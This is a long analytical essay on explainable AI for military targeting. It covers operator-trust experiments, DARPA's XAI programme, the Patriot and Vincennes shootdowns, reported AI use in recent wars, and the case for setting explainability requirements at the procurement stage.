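RoboLeader made 18 suggestions to each of 60 people over three missions, of which 12 were right and six were wrong. The researchers divided the people into three equal groups. The first group saw only the suggested detour, the second also saw the reason for it, and the third saw the detour, the reason and how old the underlying information was, for instance one, four or six hours.

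| Average per person, unless stated | Suggestion only | With reason | With reason and its age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Correct route decisions, out of 18 | 14.10 | 15.70 | 14.70 |
| People who accepted no wrong suggestion, out of 20 | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Trust score, from 12 to 84 | 58.55 | 54.40 | 61.60 |
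| Usability score, from 8 to 56 | 46.75 | 40.75 | 45.75 |

Accepting every suggestion would have scored 12 out of 18, and all three groups did better than that. Participants accepted about two-thirds fewer wrong suggestions when the suggestions came with reasons. They also rejected slightly more right ones, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. They took no longer to decide. A reason such as "fog" presumably gave them something specific to check against the messages from command.

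The last group, who saw the age of the report as well as the reason, accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as people who saw the reason alone. Knowing the age should have helped, since six-hour-old news of fog is less useful than one-hour-old news. Wright and colleagues had expected that some access to the agent's reasoning would help and that more would overload people. They attribute the result to information that participants found ambiguous.

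The averages hide large differences between participants, though. Twelve of the 60 participants made all 18 decisions correctly, and six of them were in the group that saw the age of the information. The other 14 people in that group accepted nearly four of the six wrong suggestions on average. The extra detail may have suited some people and confused others. A message that a report is four hours old doesn't include instructions for handling it, and a rule learned in training ("ignore anything over three hours unless command confirms it") might have helped. This is a guess that needs testing, since each group had only 20 people.

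The group that made the best decisions gave RoboLeader the lowest average scores for both trust and usability. The groups were small, so the difference in trust could be chance, but the difference in usability between that group and the one without reasons is harder to dismiss. An army that relied on user questionnaires to choose among these three displays would probably have rejected the one that produced the best decisions.

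In a second experiment, participants could also see hazards on the suggested detour. Access to RoboLeader's reasons then made little difference to how often they accepted wrong suggestions, and differences between individuals mattered more. Explanations seem to help most when people have little other information, so an analyst with a second sensor on the barn might gain less from an overlay than one who has only the video.

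Two features of the first experiment probably affected the results. Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, but the simulation then paused until they decided, so reading a reason took no mission time. The video analyst cannot pause events while reading. The researchers also told participants that the detour was at least as safe as the original route. This made accepting a wrong suggestion fairly harmless, which may have encouraged participants to do it, whereas an analyst who accepts a box around a harvester could be making a far more serious mistake.

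### DARPA's four years

While the Army was studying agents that plan, DARPA was funding a much broader attempt to make machine learning explainable. It formulated its explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran the research from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). In a 2017 programme update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, David Gunning listed six questions that users would want answered. They would want to know why the system produced a particular output and why it didn't choose an alternative. They would also want to know when the system generally works, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct a mistake.

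The general questions are close to what Hoffman's interviewees later asked for. DARPA also funded those interviews, which provided some of the evidence that engineers were concentrating on single outputs, a topic the interviewees talked about less.

In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe the programme's three lines of work. Researchers would develop models that are easier to explain, design interfaces that present the explanations, and study what makes an explanation work psychologically. The development teams took on the first two. The plan included experiments with users because a clever model or an attractive interface is not in itself evidence that users understand more.

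Gunning and Aha wanted users to understand a system's decisions and trust them "appropriately". The 2021 retrospective omits that word, giving the aim as enabling users to "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. This may only be a shorter summary, but raising trust and making it appropriate are different aims that would need different experiments. A questionnaire would be enough to measure whether trust rose, but to test whether it was appropriate, the researchers would have to include wrong outputs and count how many of them people caught.

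Mohan reports, as one lesson from the programme's evaluations, that the mental effort of interpreting an explanation can make people perform worse. The Army's findings on workload seem to contradict this, but RoboLeader's explanation was a short text message, which takes less work to interpret than a coloured overlay on a crowded image. If the analyst spends three seconds on the overlay for each of 100 boxes, she spends five minutes looking at explanations while the video keeps running.

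Mohan concludes that users need training to interpret the explanations they get. Alternatively, systems could show fewer explanations, for example only when the score is low or the scene is unfamiliar.

### More trust, no better decisions

An invented example shows how an explanation can succeed with users and still fail. A system gives an operator 200 cues marking possible vehicles, of which 160 are right and 40 are wrong. The operator works through the same 200 cues under three conditions, without remembering the earlier rounds.

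In the first condition, the operator sees only the cues. In the second, each cue comes with a fluent, confident reason, such as "hull and gun barrel consistent with a tank", whether or not the cue is right. In the third, she gets no reasons, but a warning appears when the scene differs from the footage the developer used to train the system.

| | No explanation | Persuasive reason | Failure warning |
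|---|---|---|---|
| Right cues accepted, out of 160 | 155 | 158 | 150 |
| Wrong cues rejected, out of 40 | 10 | 6 | 26 |
| Correct decisions, out of 200 | 165 (82.5%) | 164 (82%) | 176 (88%) |
| All cues accepted | 185 | 192 | 164 |
| Share of accepted cues that are wrong | 16% | 18% | 9% |

With the persuasive reasons, the operator accepts 192 cues instead of 185. If the army asked her, she would probably say she trusts the system more, and her behaviour would support that. But she makes one more mistake than before, because she accepts three more right cues and four more wrong ones. With the warning, she accepts far fewer cues and gets 11 more decisions right, though she might well call that version annoying.

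Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey (2022) distinguish descriptive explanations, which inform a person's decision, from prescriptive ones, which guide the person towards a predetermined choice. The reasons in the second condition look descriptive but are prescriptive in effect. Because they always support accepting the cue, they give no information about whether it is right.

Counting correct decisions treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. Compared with no explanation, the warning makes the operator reject five more real vehicles and accept 16 fewer false ones. It does more harm than good only if missing a real vehicle is more than 3.2 times as harmful as accepting a false one. A ship's crew watching for incoming missiles could reasonably think it is, but a commander deciding whether to fire at something beside a barn would find that hard to justify.

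By the same arithmetic, persuasive explanations can help an operator who starts out too suspicious. Suppose a colleague distrusts the system, accepts only 110 of the 160 right cues and rejects 34 of the 40 wrong ones. She makes 144 correct decisions, or 72 per cent, fewer than the 160 she would make by accepting everything. If the confident reasons lead her to accept 140 right cues and reject 28 wrong ones, she makes 168 correct decisions, or 84 per cent, even though she catches fewer wrong cues. Whether an army's explanations should raise or lower acceptance therefore depends on whether its operators already trust the system too little or too much.

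### Do soldiers trust AI too much or too little?

Two studies from 2026 suggest that operators don't always trust military AI too much, although much of the worry about it assumes they will.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The paper compares the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries, who had earlier taken part in an identical experiment.

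West Point cadets were less prone than the public to follow bad advice from an algorithm, and their trust was better calibrated overall. The results favoured one of the researchers' two opposing hypotheses, that cadets might rely on AI less because West Point teaches all of them something about it and they expect to use it in combat one day. The other hypothesis was that cadets might rely on it too much, because armies value speed and because officers who know the limits of human judgement may overrate a machine's judgement.

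Kahn and colleagues tentatively credit the cadets' training but acknowledge they can't prove it. West Point also selects its cadets, and the people it admits may have been harder to mislead even before their training. The 236 cadets volunteered from among 529 on a compulsory course, and they earned 0.1 per cent of the course's points for a survey that took a median of 12 minutes. The public had also answered earlier, when fewer people were used to AI tools.

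The experiment did not test explanations, but its results are relevant to studies that do. If trained soldiers overrely on advice less than civilians do, an explanation that keeps civilians from following bad advice has less to correct in soldiers. The cadets also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, as did the traffic managers in the experiment that Baber's team described, whereas the drone tool shows the box before the analyst has formed an opinion. Asking people to answer first may make them harder to sway, and it would be easy to try with analysts when time allows.

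The other study comes closest to directly testing explanations in military targeting. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real AI system that supports targeting decisions. According to the abstract, which Schneier reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice because it comes from a machine. The aversion was particularly strong when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

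Explainable AI features reduced the aversion, and the researchers say the features also led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. This experiment had the largest sample of any of these experiments, its participants had military experience, and its display resembled one in real use, so it is more relevant to operators than a study of students.

It is less clear whether the explanations improved the decisions. A participant who becomes less averse to the machine will approve more of its recommendations. In the invented example, this helped the suspicious colleague but slightly harmed the operator who already accepted nearly everything. The abstract doesn't report how many right recommendations participants accepted or how many wrong ones they rejected, and a decision about acceptable collateral damage may not have an agreed right answer. If an explanation leads more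 officers to approve a strike, someone has to check whether the target warranted it before counting the change as an improvement.

The two studies also don't show that soldiers in a war will be as cautious. Aversion to a machine may be easier to maintain in a survey, where participants have time to think and no commander is waiting. Participants may also have given the answer they thought a responsible soldier should give.

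### From the laboratory to the screen

In the experiments here that report their participants, only the cadets and the Israeli personnel were military. RoboLeader's 60 supervisors came through a University of Central Florida recruitment system open to students and local people, and their average age was 21. The researchers trained them for about an hour and a half and tested them for about two hours. Three other recruits fell asleep during their sessions. By contrast, people who use a system every day for months will learn some of its faults without any explanation, and they may also stop reading explanations they have seen many times.

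The error rates are a more serious problem. RoboLeader was wrong in a third of its suggestions, and the agent in the 2016 experiment was wrong in three missions out of eight. Researchers need many errors to measure how people handle wrong advice. But few armies would buy a system that is wrong so often, and what helps operators use it can make them perform worse with a more reliable system.

Suppose the operator in the invented example reacts to the failure warning just as before, but the system is now wrong in only 20 of every 1,000 cues. Compared with having no explanation, she catches about eight more of the wrong cues and rejects about 31 more of the right ones. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the warning does more good than harm only when the system is wrong more than about 7 per cent of the time. She would now make more correct decisions with the persuasive reasons than with the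 warning or no explanation, and more still if she accepted every cue. A well-designed warning would appear less often on a more accurate system, so the real cut-off could be much lower, but the experiments can't show where it is.

People make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, according to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that Kahn and colleagues cite. An analyst who has seen 300 correct boxes in a row will probably look less carefully at the next one. Wright's participants received two wrong suggestions in each half-hour mission, so they had good reason to stay alert.

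Experimenters also know the right answer to every question they set, but an army often doesn't. If an analyst rejects the box an AI has drawn around an object by a barn and the drone flies on, she may never find out whether the object was a harvester or a gun, so nobody can score her decision.

An army could avoid some of these problems by testing its own analysts on recorded footage in which it already knows what each object is. The test would still be long if the tool made errors at a realistic rate. If the tool is wrong 2 per cent of the time, an analyst would have to see about 2,000 boxes for the army to learn how she handles 40 wrong ones. The army could shorten the test by adding errors, but she would soon notice that the tool had become less reliable and would probably check it more carefully than she does at work.

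## What accidents and wartime use show

Researchers can choose when software will be wrong in an experiment, but not in a war. Most of the public evidence about operators who followed a wrong output in wartime comes from inquiries into a few disasters. The most useful of these concern the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

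Patriot tracks objects by radar, classifies them as aircraft or as types of missile, and fires interceptors at the hostile ones. An operator must authorise firing in semi-automatic mode, whereas in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF board of inquiry, the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared on their screen. It indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired in self-defence,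 as their rules allowed.

Patriot had classified the aircraft by its flight profile and other characteristics, including the missing IFF reply. The criteria in its computer were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

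According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives a figure of less than 10 seconds. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led its study of the shootdowns, and MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting systems to the soldiers who use them. He gives his figure in passing, in a sentence about ballistic missiles, and the two figures may measure different stages of the decision. The difference matters because a crew could read a short explanation in a minute but probably not in 10 seconds. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led Patriot to reclassify it.

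The Patriot crew had little reason to wait, because the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board describes this crew as fully trained and FlightGlobal calls them newly trained, and both descriptions can be true. But their training had focused on generic threats rather than on the threats in Iraq or on spotting false alarms. A separate US Central Command report, which FlightGlobal quotes, also found that they had followed existing procedures.

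They were also short of information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. They could send the encrypted IFF query, but nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its aircrew didn't know about, most likely in the power supply.

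If the screen had also given a reason for the symbol, such as "flight profile matches anti-radiation missile; no friendly reply", the explanation would have been true and faithful, but it would probably have made the crew more confident in a wrong answer. A more useful line would have been "descending aircraft can also match; unencrypted codes not loaded", because it would have shown them how weak the evidence was. The board did not make this finding; it is a reconstruction.

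### The F/A-18

After the first shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot fired. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that they ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. A battery could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

Then the screens showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Hawley says investigators later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. He either didn't know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no missile and locked on to the F/A-18.

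Hawley's 2007 account is simply that Patriot misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. If so, the operator needed to know which features caused the error, but if the track was false, the operator needed a warning that there might be nothing there. In either case, the director also needed to know what the battery would do when he gave his order. A line such as "AUTOMATIC: will fire when launchers are ready" would have told him without explaining the classification. Such a line is close to the feedback on system status that Directive 3000.09 now requires.

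Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that a military investigation traced the shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this unwarranted and called it an obvious case of hindsight bias. He thought the crews in both incidents did what the Army had taught them.

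### What the Army already knew

Operational tests before the war repeatedly showed the Army that Patriot could confuse one kind of object with another, according to Hawley. The developers didn't fully correct the problem, and the information didn't reach operator training or tactics. The people responsible for testing assumed that operators would make up for the errors but never checked whether they could.

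So the Army sent the crews to Iraq without teaching them, as it could have, that the system sometimes mistakes aircraft for missiles, and in which conditions. This global explanation would have needed no new technology and taken no time during an engagement. It is the most persuasive example in the Patriot case of an explanation that might have prevented a death, although a crew that had heard it might still have fired at a symbol coming straight at them.

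The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, looked at Patriot's whole record in the invasion. Its full report is classified, but the public summary counts nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, eight of them successful and the ninth probably so. The panel judged the missile defence a substantial success. It also described three shortfalls:

- The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises.
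- Air defence systems didn't share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software suited heavy missile attacks, but not a sky full of friendly aircraft.

Patriot made only 11 engagements in those 30 days, and two of them (18 per cent) shot down friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, so the rate per sortie was very low, at one shootdown for every 20,500. When real targets are so rare compared with friendly aircraft, even a very accurate classifier can be wrong about a worrying share of the objects it identifies as targets. A figure for overall accuracy would have reassured the crew, but telling them that most objects they saw would be friendly might have made them hesitate.

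The panel recommended fixing the IFF system, improving the shared air picture, and giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training. Hawley's team recommended rethinking the division of work between Patriot and its crew and developing more expert crews. The RAF board made 12 recommendations, including research into how the Tornado's IFF fails and closer coordination between those who plan air operations and those who run them. The head of RAF Strike Command added that the cockpit should warn the crew of every kind of IFF failure.

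The Army did some of this. By 2017, according to Hawley, it accepted that Patriot could be wrong and taught trainees to query the system to confirm or reject a classification, which is very close to asking for an explanation. But the Army hadn't lengthened training much, and crews still made similar errors in tests of new software, especially when events didn't follow the script. Hawley has a stake in this argument, since he had warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in 1992, but the Defense Science Board reached much the same view of the operators' role.

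### An airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. Its crew thought the airliner was an F-14 fighter descending to attack them. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official investigation concluded that the crew had misinterpreted the computer's data on altitude, speed and bearing.

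The display made that easier. The main Aegis screen didn't show speed or altitude, so an officer had to call them up on a smaller one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet* added that Captain Will Rogers was probably watching the large screens, so he depended on others to tell him the altitude. Both articles appeared before the official findings. A single altitude reading also doesn't show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending, so whoever reads it has to remember the previous number or look again.

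Rogers asked for an update on the aircraft by its computer-generated track number, 4474, and was told that track 4474 was descending at 450 knots, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. *The Vicennes [sic] incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, examines one possible explanation, that the computer-assigned numbers of Flight 655 and another aircraft were swapped, which would mean Rogers got an accurate answer about the wrong aircraft.

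Radar on a smaller ship nearby, USS *Sides*, also showed the aircraft climbing gradually. The ship's captain, David Carlson, noted that the aircraft wasn't giving off an F-14's electronic emissions and concluded it was a civilian airliner. He didn't pass this on, because he assumed the more advanced Aegis radar gave *Vincennes* a better picture than he had.

The first public account repeated the crew's mistake. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially described the aircraft as diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, whereas Fogarty put it at 10,000 feet and climbing. The ship's computer records made the correction possible, which is a good argument for traceability. When officials released Fogarty's findings, they announced changes to the devices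 that display critical information about approaching targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

The Patriot crew believed a wrong classification from their system, while the Aegis crew misread correct data. An explanation of why Aegis had recorded a climb would have been useless to a crew that hadn't noticed the reading. An upward arrow beside the aircraft on the main screen would have been better.

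### What carries over to machine learning

Neither system used machine learning, which limits the comparison with systems that do. People wrote Patriot's classification rules, and *Vincennes* also ran conventional software. Because people could read Patriot's criteria, the RAF board could state exactly why it had misclassified the Tornado as a missile and could recommend tighter criteria. An investigator looking into the combine harvester by the barn may find no such criteria, and the likely remedy would be to retrain the model and see whether it improved.

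The Tornado case also slightly weakens the argument for readable models, because a readable rule helps only if somebody reads it and sees what else it would match. Patriot's rules were readable, but the crew who depended on them had never learned how broad they were.

Much of the rest does carry over, because it concerns people. Patriot crews moved from operating a system to supervising it, and Hawley argues that supervising requires more expertise than operating did. One general described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had made the Army complacent, much as 300 correct boxes in a row might make the video analyst complacent. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in effect, fully automated.

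### Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Evidence about AI in current wars comes mostly from journalists and official statements, and is weaker than evidence from an inquiry with access to logs and witnesses.

The best-known allegations concern Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, software that the Israeli army reportedly used to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The investigation relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the army didn't require officers to examine why the software had picked someone, or the raw intelligence behind the choice. They described checks of about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and said the army knew that about 10 per cent of the markings were wrong.

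The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

If the officers' account is right, a better explanation on the screen would have changed little, because nobody following the procedure had a reason to read it. About 10 in 100 markings would be wrong, and checking the person's sex would catch only the wrongly marked women. If the military's account is right, the quality of the independent examination matters more. The allegations also fit poorly with the algorithm aversion found in the Israeli experiments, though those participants weren't working through dozens of targets a day.

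Ukraine's defence ministry said in 2024 that Avengers, its software for finding vehicles in drone and camera video, was detecting about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. This total is not enough to determine how many detections were wrong, what the software showed beside each one or how long anyone looked, but it allows a rough estimate of the work. Checking every detection for five seconds would take about 17 hours a week, which one person could do. Checking each for a minute would take 200 hours, or five people working full time. The time an analyst has to question each detection therefore depends partly on how many analysts the army assigns.

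The 2026 strikes on Iran are harder still to assess. In a Deccan Herald opinion article, Vidhi Sharma and Sagar Vishnoi of Future Shift Labs wrote that US and Israeli forces had reportedly struck more than a thousand sites. They say that AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude, combined human intelligence, satellite images and targeting data for analysts but did not trigger attacks. The article doesn't identify who reported Claude's role or include a response from either military. It also doesn't describe the sources or confidence levels the analysts saw, or how long they had to check a result. Sharma and Vishnoi also argue, in general and not about these strikes, that AI can shorten decisions from days to hours or even minutes, and that armies should therefore keep audit logs and reviewable records of reasoning.

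### Which failures an explanation could have fixed

Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* sets out six dimensions of human control over AI, developed in NATO research. It treats having time to decide, understanding the situation and understanding the system as separate, and a person can have one without the others. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little time to decide and little understanding of either the situation or the system. Captain Carlson understood the situation well but had no effect on the outcome.

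The table sorts the main failures in the three shootdowns. The last column is a judgement, since the official inquiries weren't designed to test explanations.

| What went wrong | Most direct remedy | Would an explanation have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot crews didn't know it could misclassify aircraft | Teach them its known faults | Probably, as a global explanation in training |
| Broad criteria fitted the Tornado | Tighter criteria | Only if it showed what else would fit |
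| The battery lacked data links and some IFF codes | Deliver the equipment and load the codes | Not by itself, but a warning about missing information might have |
| The Tornado's crew didn't know their IFF had failed | A cockpit warning | No |
| Patriot tracked a missile that didn't exist | Better handling of interference | Perhaps, if it showed that the track was doubtful |
| "Ready" meant "fire" in automatic mode | Clearer orders and a clear display of the mode | Yes, if it showed what the system would do next |
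| The *Vincennes* crew thought the airliner was descending | Altitude and its direction on the main screen | No, because the data was already right |
| *Sides* didn't share its assessment | A procedure for reporting disagreement | No |

Most explanation methods give a reason for the individual classification, which does not clearly address any of these failures. The more promising entries involve knowing how the system tends to behave, what information is missing and what the system is about to do. Hoffman's interviewees asked for similar things, although three accidents could easily give a misleading picture.

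The table has no separate row for time pressure because it made nearly every problem worse. With more time, the Patriot crew might have spared the Tornado even without an explanation from the system, but if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, the same delay could have killed them. Teaching operators more beforehand leaves them less to read in the minute they have to decide.

Such accidents still happen. In December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier *Harry S. Truman* and narrowly missed another. Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that a Navy investigation blamed a rapid series of missteps, after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The RAF board had found similar problems with training and equipment 20 years earlier.

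### The errors nobody investigates

Accident reports describe mistakes that nobody stopped. There is usually no inquiry when an operator rechecks a symbol, decides that it's a friendly aircraft and holds fire. The public summaries of the RAF and Defense Science Board reports don't include the number of friendly aircraft that Patriot misclassified but did not fire on in 2003.

Knowing how many errors crews caught would greatly change how we interpret the accidents. If Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft after misclassifying them, crews might have caught two of four such errors, or 38 of 40. In the second case they would have caught 95 per cent, and an army should be careful before changing a display that worked so well. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in the 1991 war, which suggests that crews did catch some errors, but anecdotes can't supply a rate.

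The reports also can't establish what would have happened otherwise. The RAF board says only that the Tornado would "probably" have been reclassified if the crew had waited. Even with access to classified information, the Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot from firing without specific permission, and Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft in that campaign. But Hawley notes that Iraq also launched no more ballistic missiles for it to engage, so nobody learned whether waiting for permission would have made Patriot too slow to stop a real attack.

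Analysts can also explain the same accidents with different theories. Hawley regards them as "normal accidents", failures that are bound to happen eventually in complex systems. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, puts more weight on how armed forces buy and develop software, including whether they listen to operators while the design can still change. Both theories fit Patriot fairly well, and two shootdowns are too few to choose between them.

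An army could collect some of the missing evidence itself by recording every output that its operators reject, along with what the object turned out to be. For the drone tool, these records would include the case where the analyst recognised the object in the box by the barn as a harvester but told nobody.

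## Whether requirements should be set at the start

To find out how many false boxes its analysts catch, an army needs a tool that saves every box together with the analyst's response. If nobody asks for this before the developer builds the tool, there will be no record of its first months in use. This is the simplest reason to set explainability requirements at the start of a programme. The wider argument goes like this:

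1. Some design choices limit what a tool can later explain, and to whom.
2. Developers and buyers make these choices early, whether or not they are thinking about explanations.
3. Changing them later costs much more, or is impossible.
4. The army knows enough at the start to ask for the right things.

If all four statements are true, the army should write down its requirements before it invites bids. The first two are hard to dispute. But software researchers disagree about how much late changes cost, and a recent hospital project gives good reason to doubt that users know in advance what they need.

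### Six choices that are hard to take back

Suppose the army buys the drone-video tool with a single opaque model inside. A year later it decides it wants the hybrid design, with separate detectors for the barrel, the tracks and the hull. The developer's footage has labels for tanks but not for their parts. If it contains 50,000 labelled tanks and marking the parts of each one takes 30 seconds, someone must spend about 417 hours labelling before retraining can start. The army must then repeat its accuracy tests, because the result is effectively a new tool. A heat map that needs no access to the model's internals would be much easier to add later.

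The answer to the commander's question about wooded farmland depends on what the developer wrote down about the training footage. Noting the place, season and terrain takes perhaps a minute per clip when the clip arrives. If nobody does it then, somebody has to watch all the clips again later and guess. If the developer has deleted the clips, or licensed them from a company that won't share the details, nobody can answer the question.

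Logging is easy to add to most software, but a log only covers events after somebody switches it on. If a unit fired on the combine harvester the week before, the investigator has no record of it. Storage also needs some planning. Saving a two-megabyte picture for each of 300 boxes takes 600 megabytes per flight. That is easy to store on the ground but awkward for a small drone to send over a weak radio link.

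Changing the words on the analyst's screen is usually a small job. Changes are harder when the tool passes its results to other systems. If the message format for the commander's map has room only for a label, a position and a score, it can't carry a note such as "doubtful near trees". Adding one means changing the software at both ends, and a second supplier may have to agree.

Computing power limits which explanations arrive in time. Cutting the wait for a heat map from 20 seconds to two takes ten times the computing power. The army can buy a bigger computer for a ground station, but extra processors on a small drone add weight and heat and drain the battery, so the engineers may have to redesign the aircraft. A warning based on disagreement among five separately trained models poses a milder version of this problem, since it needs roughly five times the computing power of one model.

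The last choice is which rights the army secures over the system. Before it signs a contract, it can make several bidders compete on these terms. Afterwards, one supplier holds the training footage, the model and the documents, and can charge what it likes for access or refuse it. If the army has no right to keep old versions of the model, the investigator can't rerun the frame that shows the harvester. Some tests of explanations also require permission to retrain the model.

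These figures are invented, and a real programme would need quotes from its supplier. But they illustrate that adding explainability later can take an afternoon, require a new aircraft, or be impossible at any price.

### SIPRI's case for the specification stage

Goussac and Boulanin apply this argument to all the principles of responsible military AI, including explainability. They want armed forces to build the principles into the specification of technical requirements, before inviting bids, because it may be difficult to "retrofit" them afterwards. They give three reasons for using procurement in this way:

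- Buyers and suppliers often make the design decisions that matter during procurement, including decisions about interpretability, oversight and how people interact with the system.
- Suppliers need to know what military customers expect. If they don't, they may build something the customer can't lawfully use.
- Legal reviews and independent tests already take place during procurement or alongside it, so much of the work has a natural home there.

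They also recommend that governments publish their expectations of suppliers, with specific figures for matters such as acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and test procedures. Suppliers could then meet the requirements from the start and avoid "costly retrofitting". Both sides would also spend less time exchanging documents before signing a contract.

The contract gets nearly as much attention as the specification. It sets out what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is responsible for which failures. It can also require the supplier to share the documents needed for a legal review, and to do so again when the model changes.

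The argument is sensible, but Goussac and Boulanin don't give an example of a programme that had to retrofit explanations, or a figure for the cost. They drew on public documents, research literature, interviews and a closed workshop. They also admit that repeated development cycles are hard to reconcile with fixed requirements. Evidence on whether late changes cost more has to come from ordinary software.

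### What late changes cost

The best-known evidence comes from software engineer Barry Boehm. His 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* included a curve, based on projects at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies, that showed the cost of fixing a mistake rising steeply the longer it stayed in the system. Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* that fixing a problem after delivery is "often 100 times more expensive" than fixing it during the requirements and design phase.

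The word "often" was added for two reasons. The ratio was closer to five to one for small, non-critical systems. Even in large critical systems, good architecture could limit the increase by confining most fixes to small, self-contained parts of the software.

A NASA study by Stecklein and colleagues uses examples closer to military equipment, including a military aircraft and a small communications satellite. If fixing a requirements error costs one unit when engineers find it straight away, it costs 3 to 8 units during design, 21 to 78 during integration and test, and from 29 to more than 1,500 once the system is in operation. The cost clearly rises the later engineers find the error, but the range is too wide to be much use for a budget.

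In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced such figures to their sources and found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or his related work. Of the nine earlier results that the NASA report listed alongside its own data, only Boehm's rested on real project data, and several of the others were fictitious examples. In many cases the original data was no longer available. Belief in the effect was still strong. When the researchers surveyed professional software engineers about 11 supposed laws of their field, the engineers agreed most with the one stating that requirements errors are the most expensive to fix late.

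The researchers then looked for the effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged their working time by the minute. The table shows how long the teams took to deal with each mistake in the requirements, depending on when they removed it.

| When the team removed the mistake | Median time | Time that one mistake in ten exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 minutes | 42 minutes |
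| Design inspection | 9 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Code inspection | 13 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Test of single units | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Integration test | 33 minutes | 95 minutes |
| Test of the whole system | 24 minutes | 126 minutes |

Mistakes that survived until the last two tests took about two or three times as long to fix as those caught immediately, but the times varied so much that this increase was not statistically significant. For mistakes made at other stages, the increase was mostly smaller, and only one group showed a statistically significant increase, which was threefold. No increase came close to a factor of 100. The researchers divided the total time of each test session among the mistakes found in it, which would, if anything, have exaggerated how long late fixes took.

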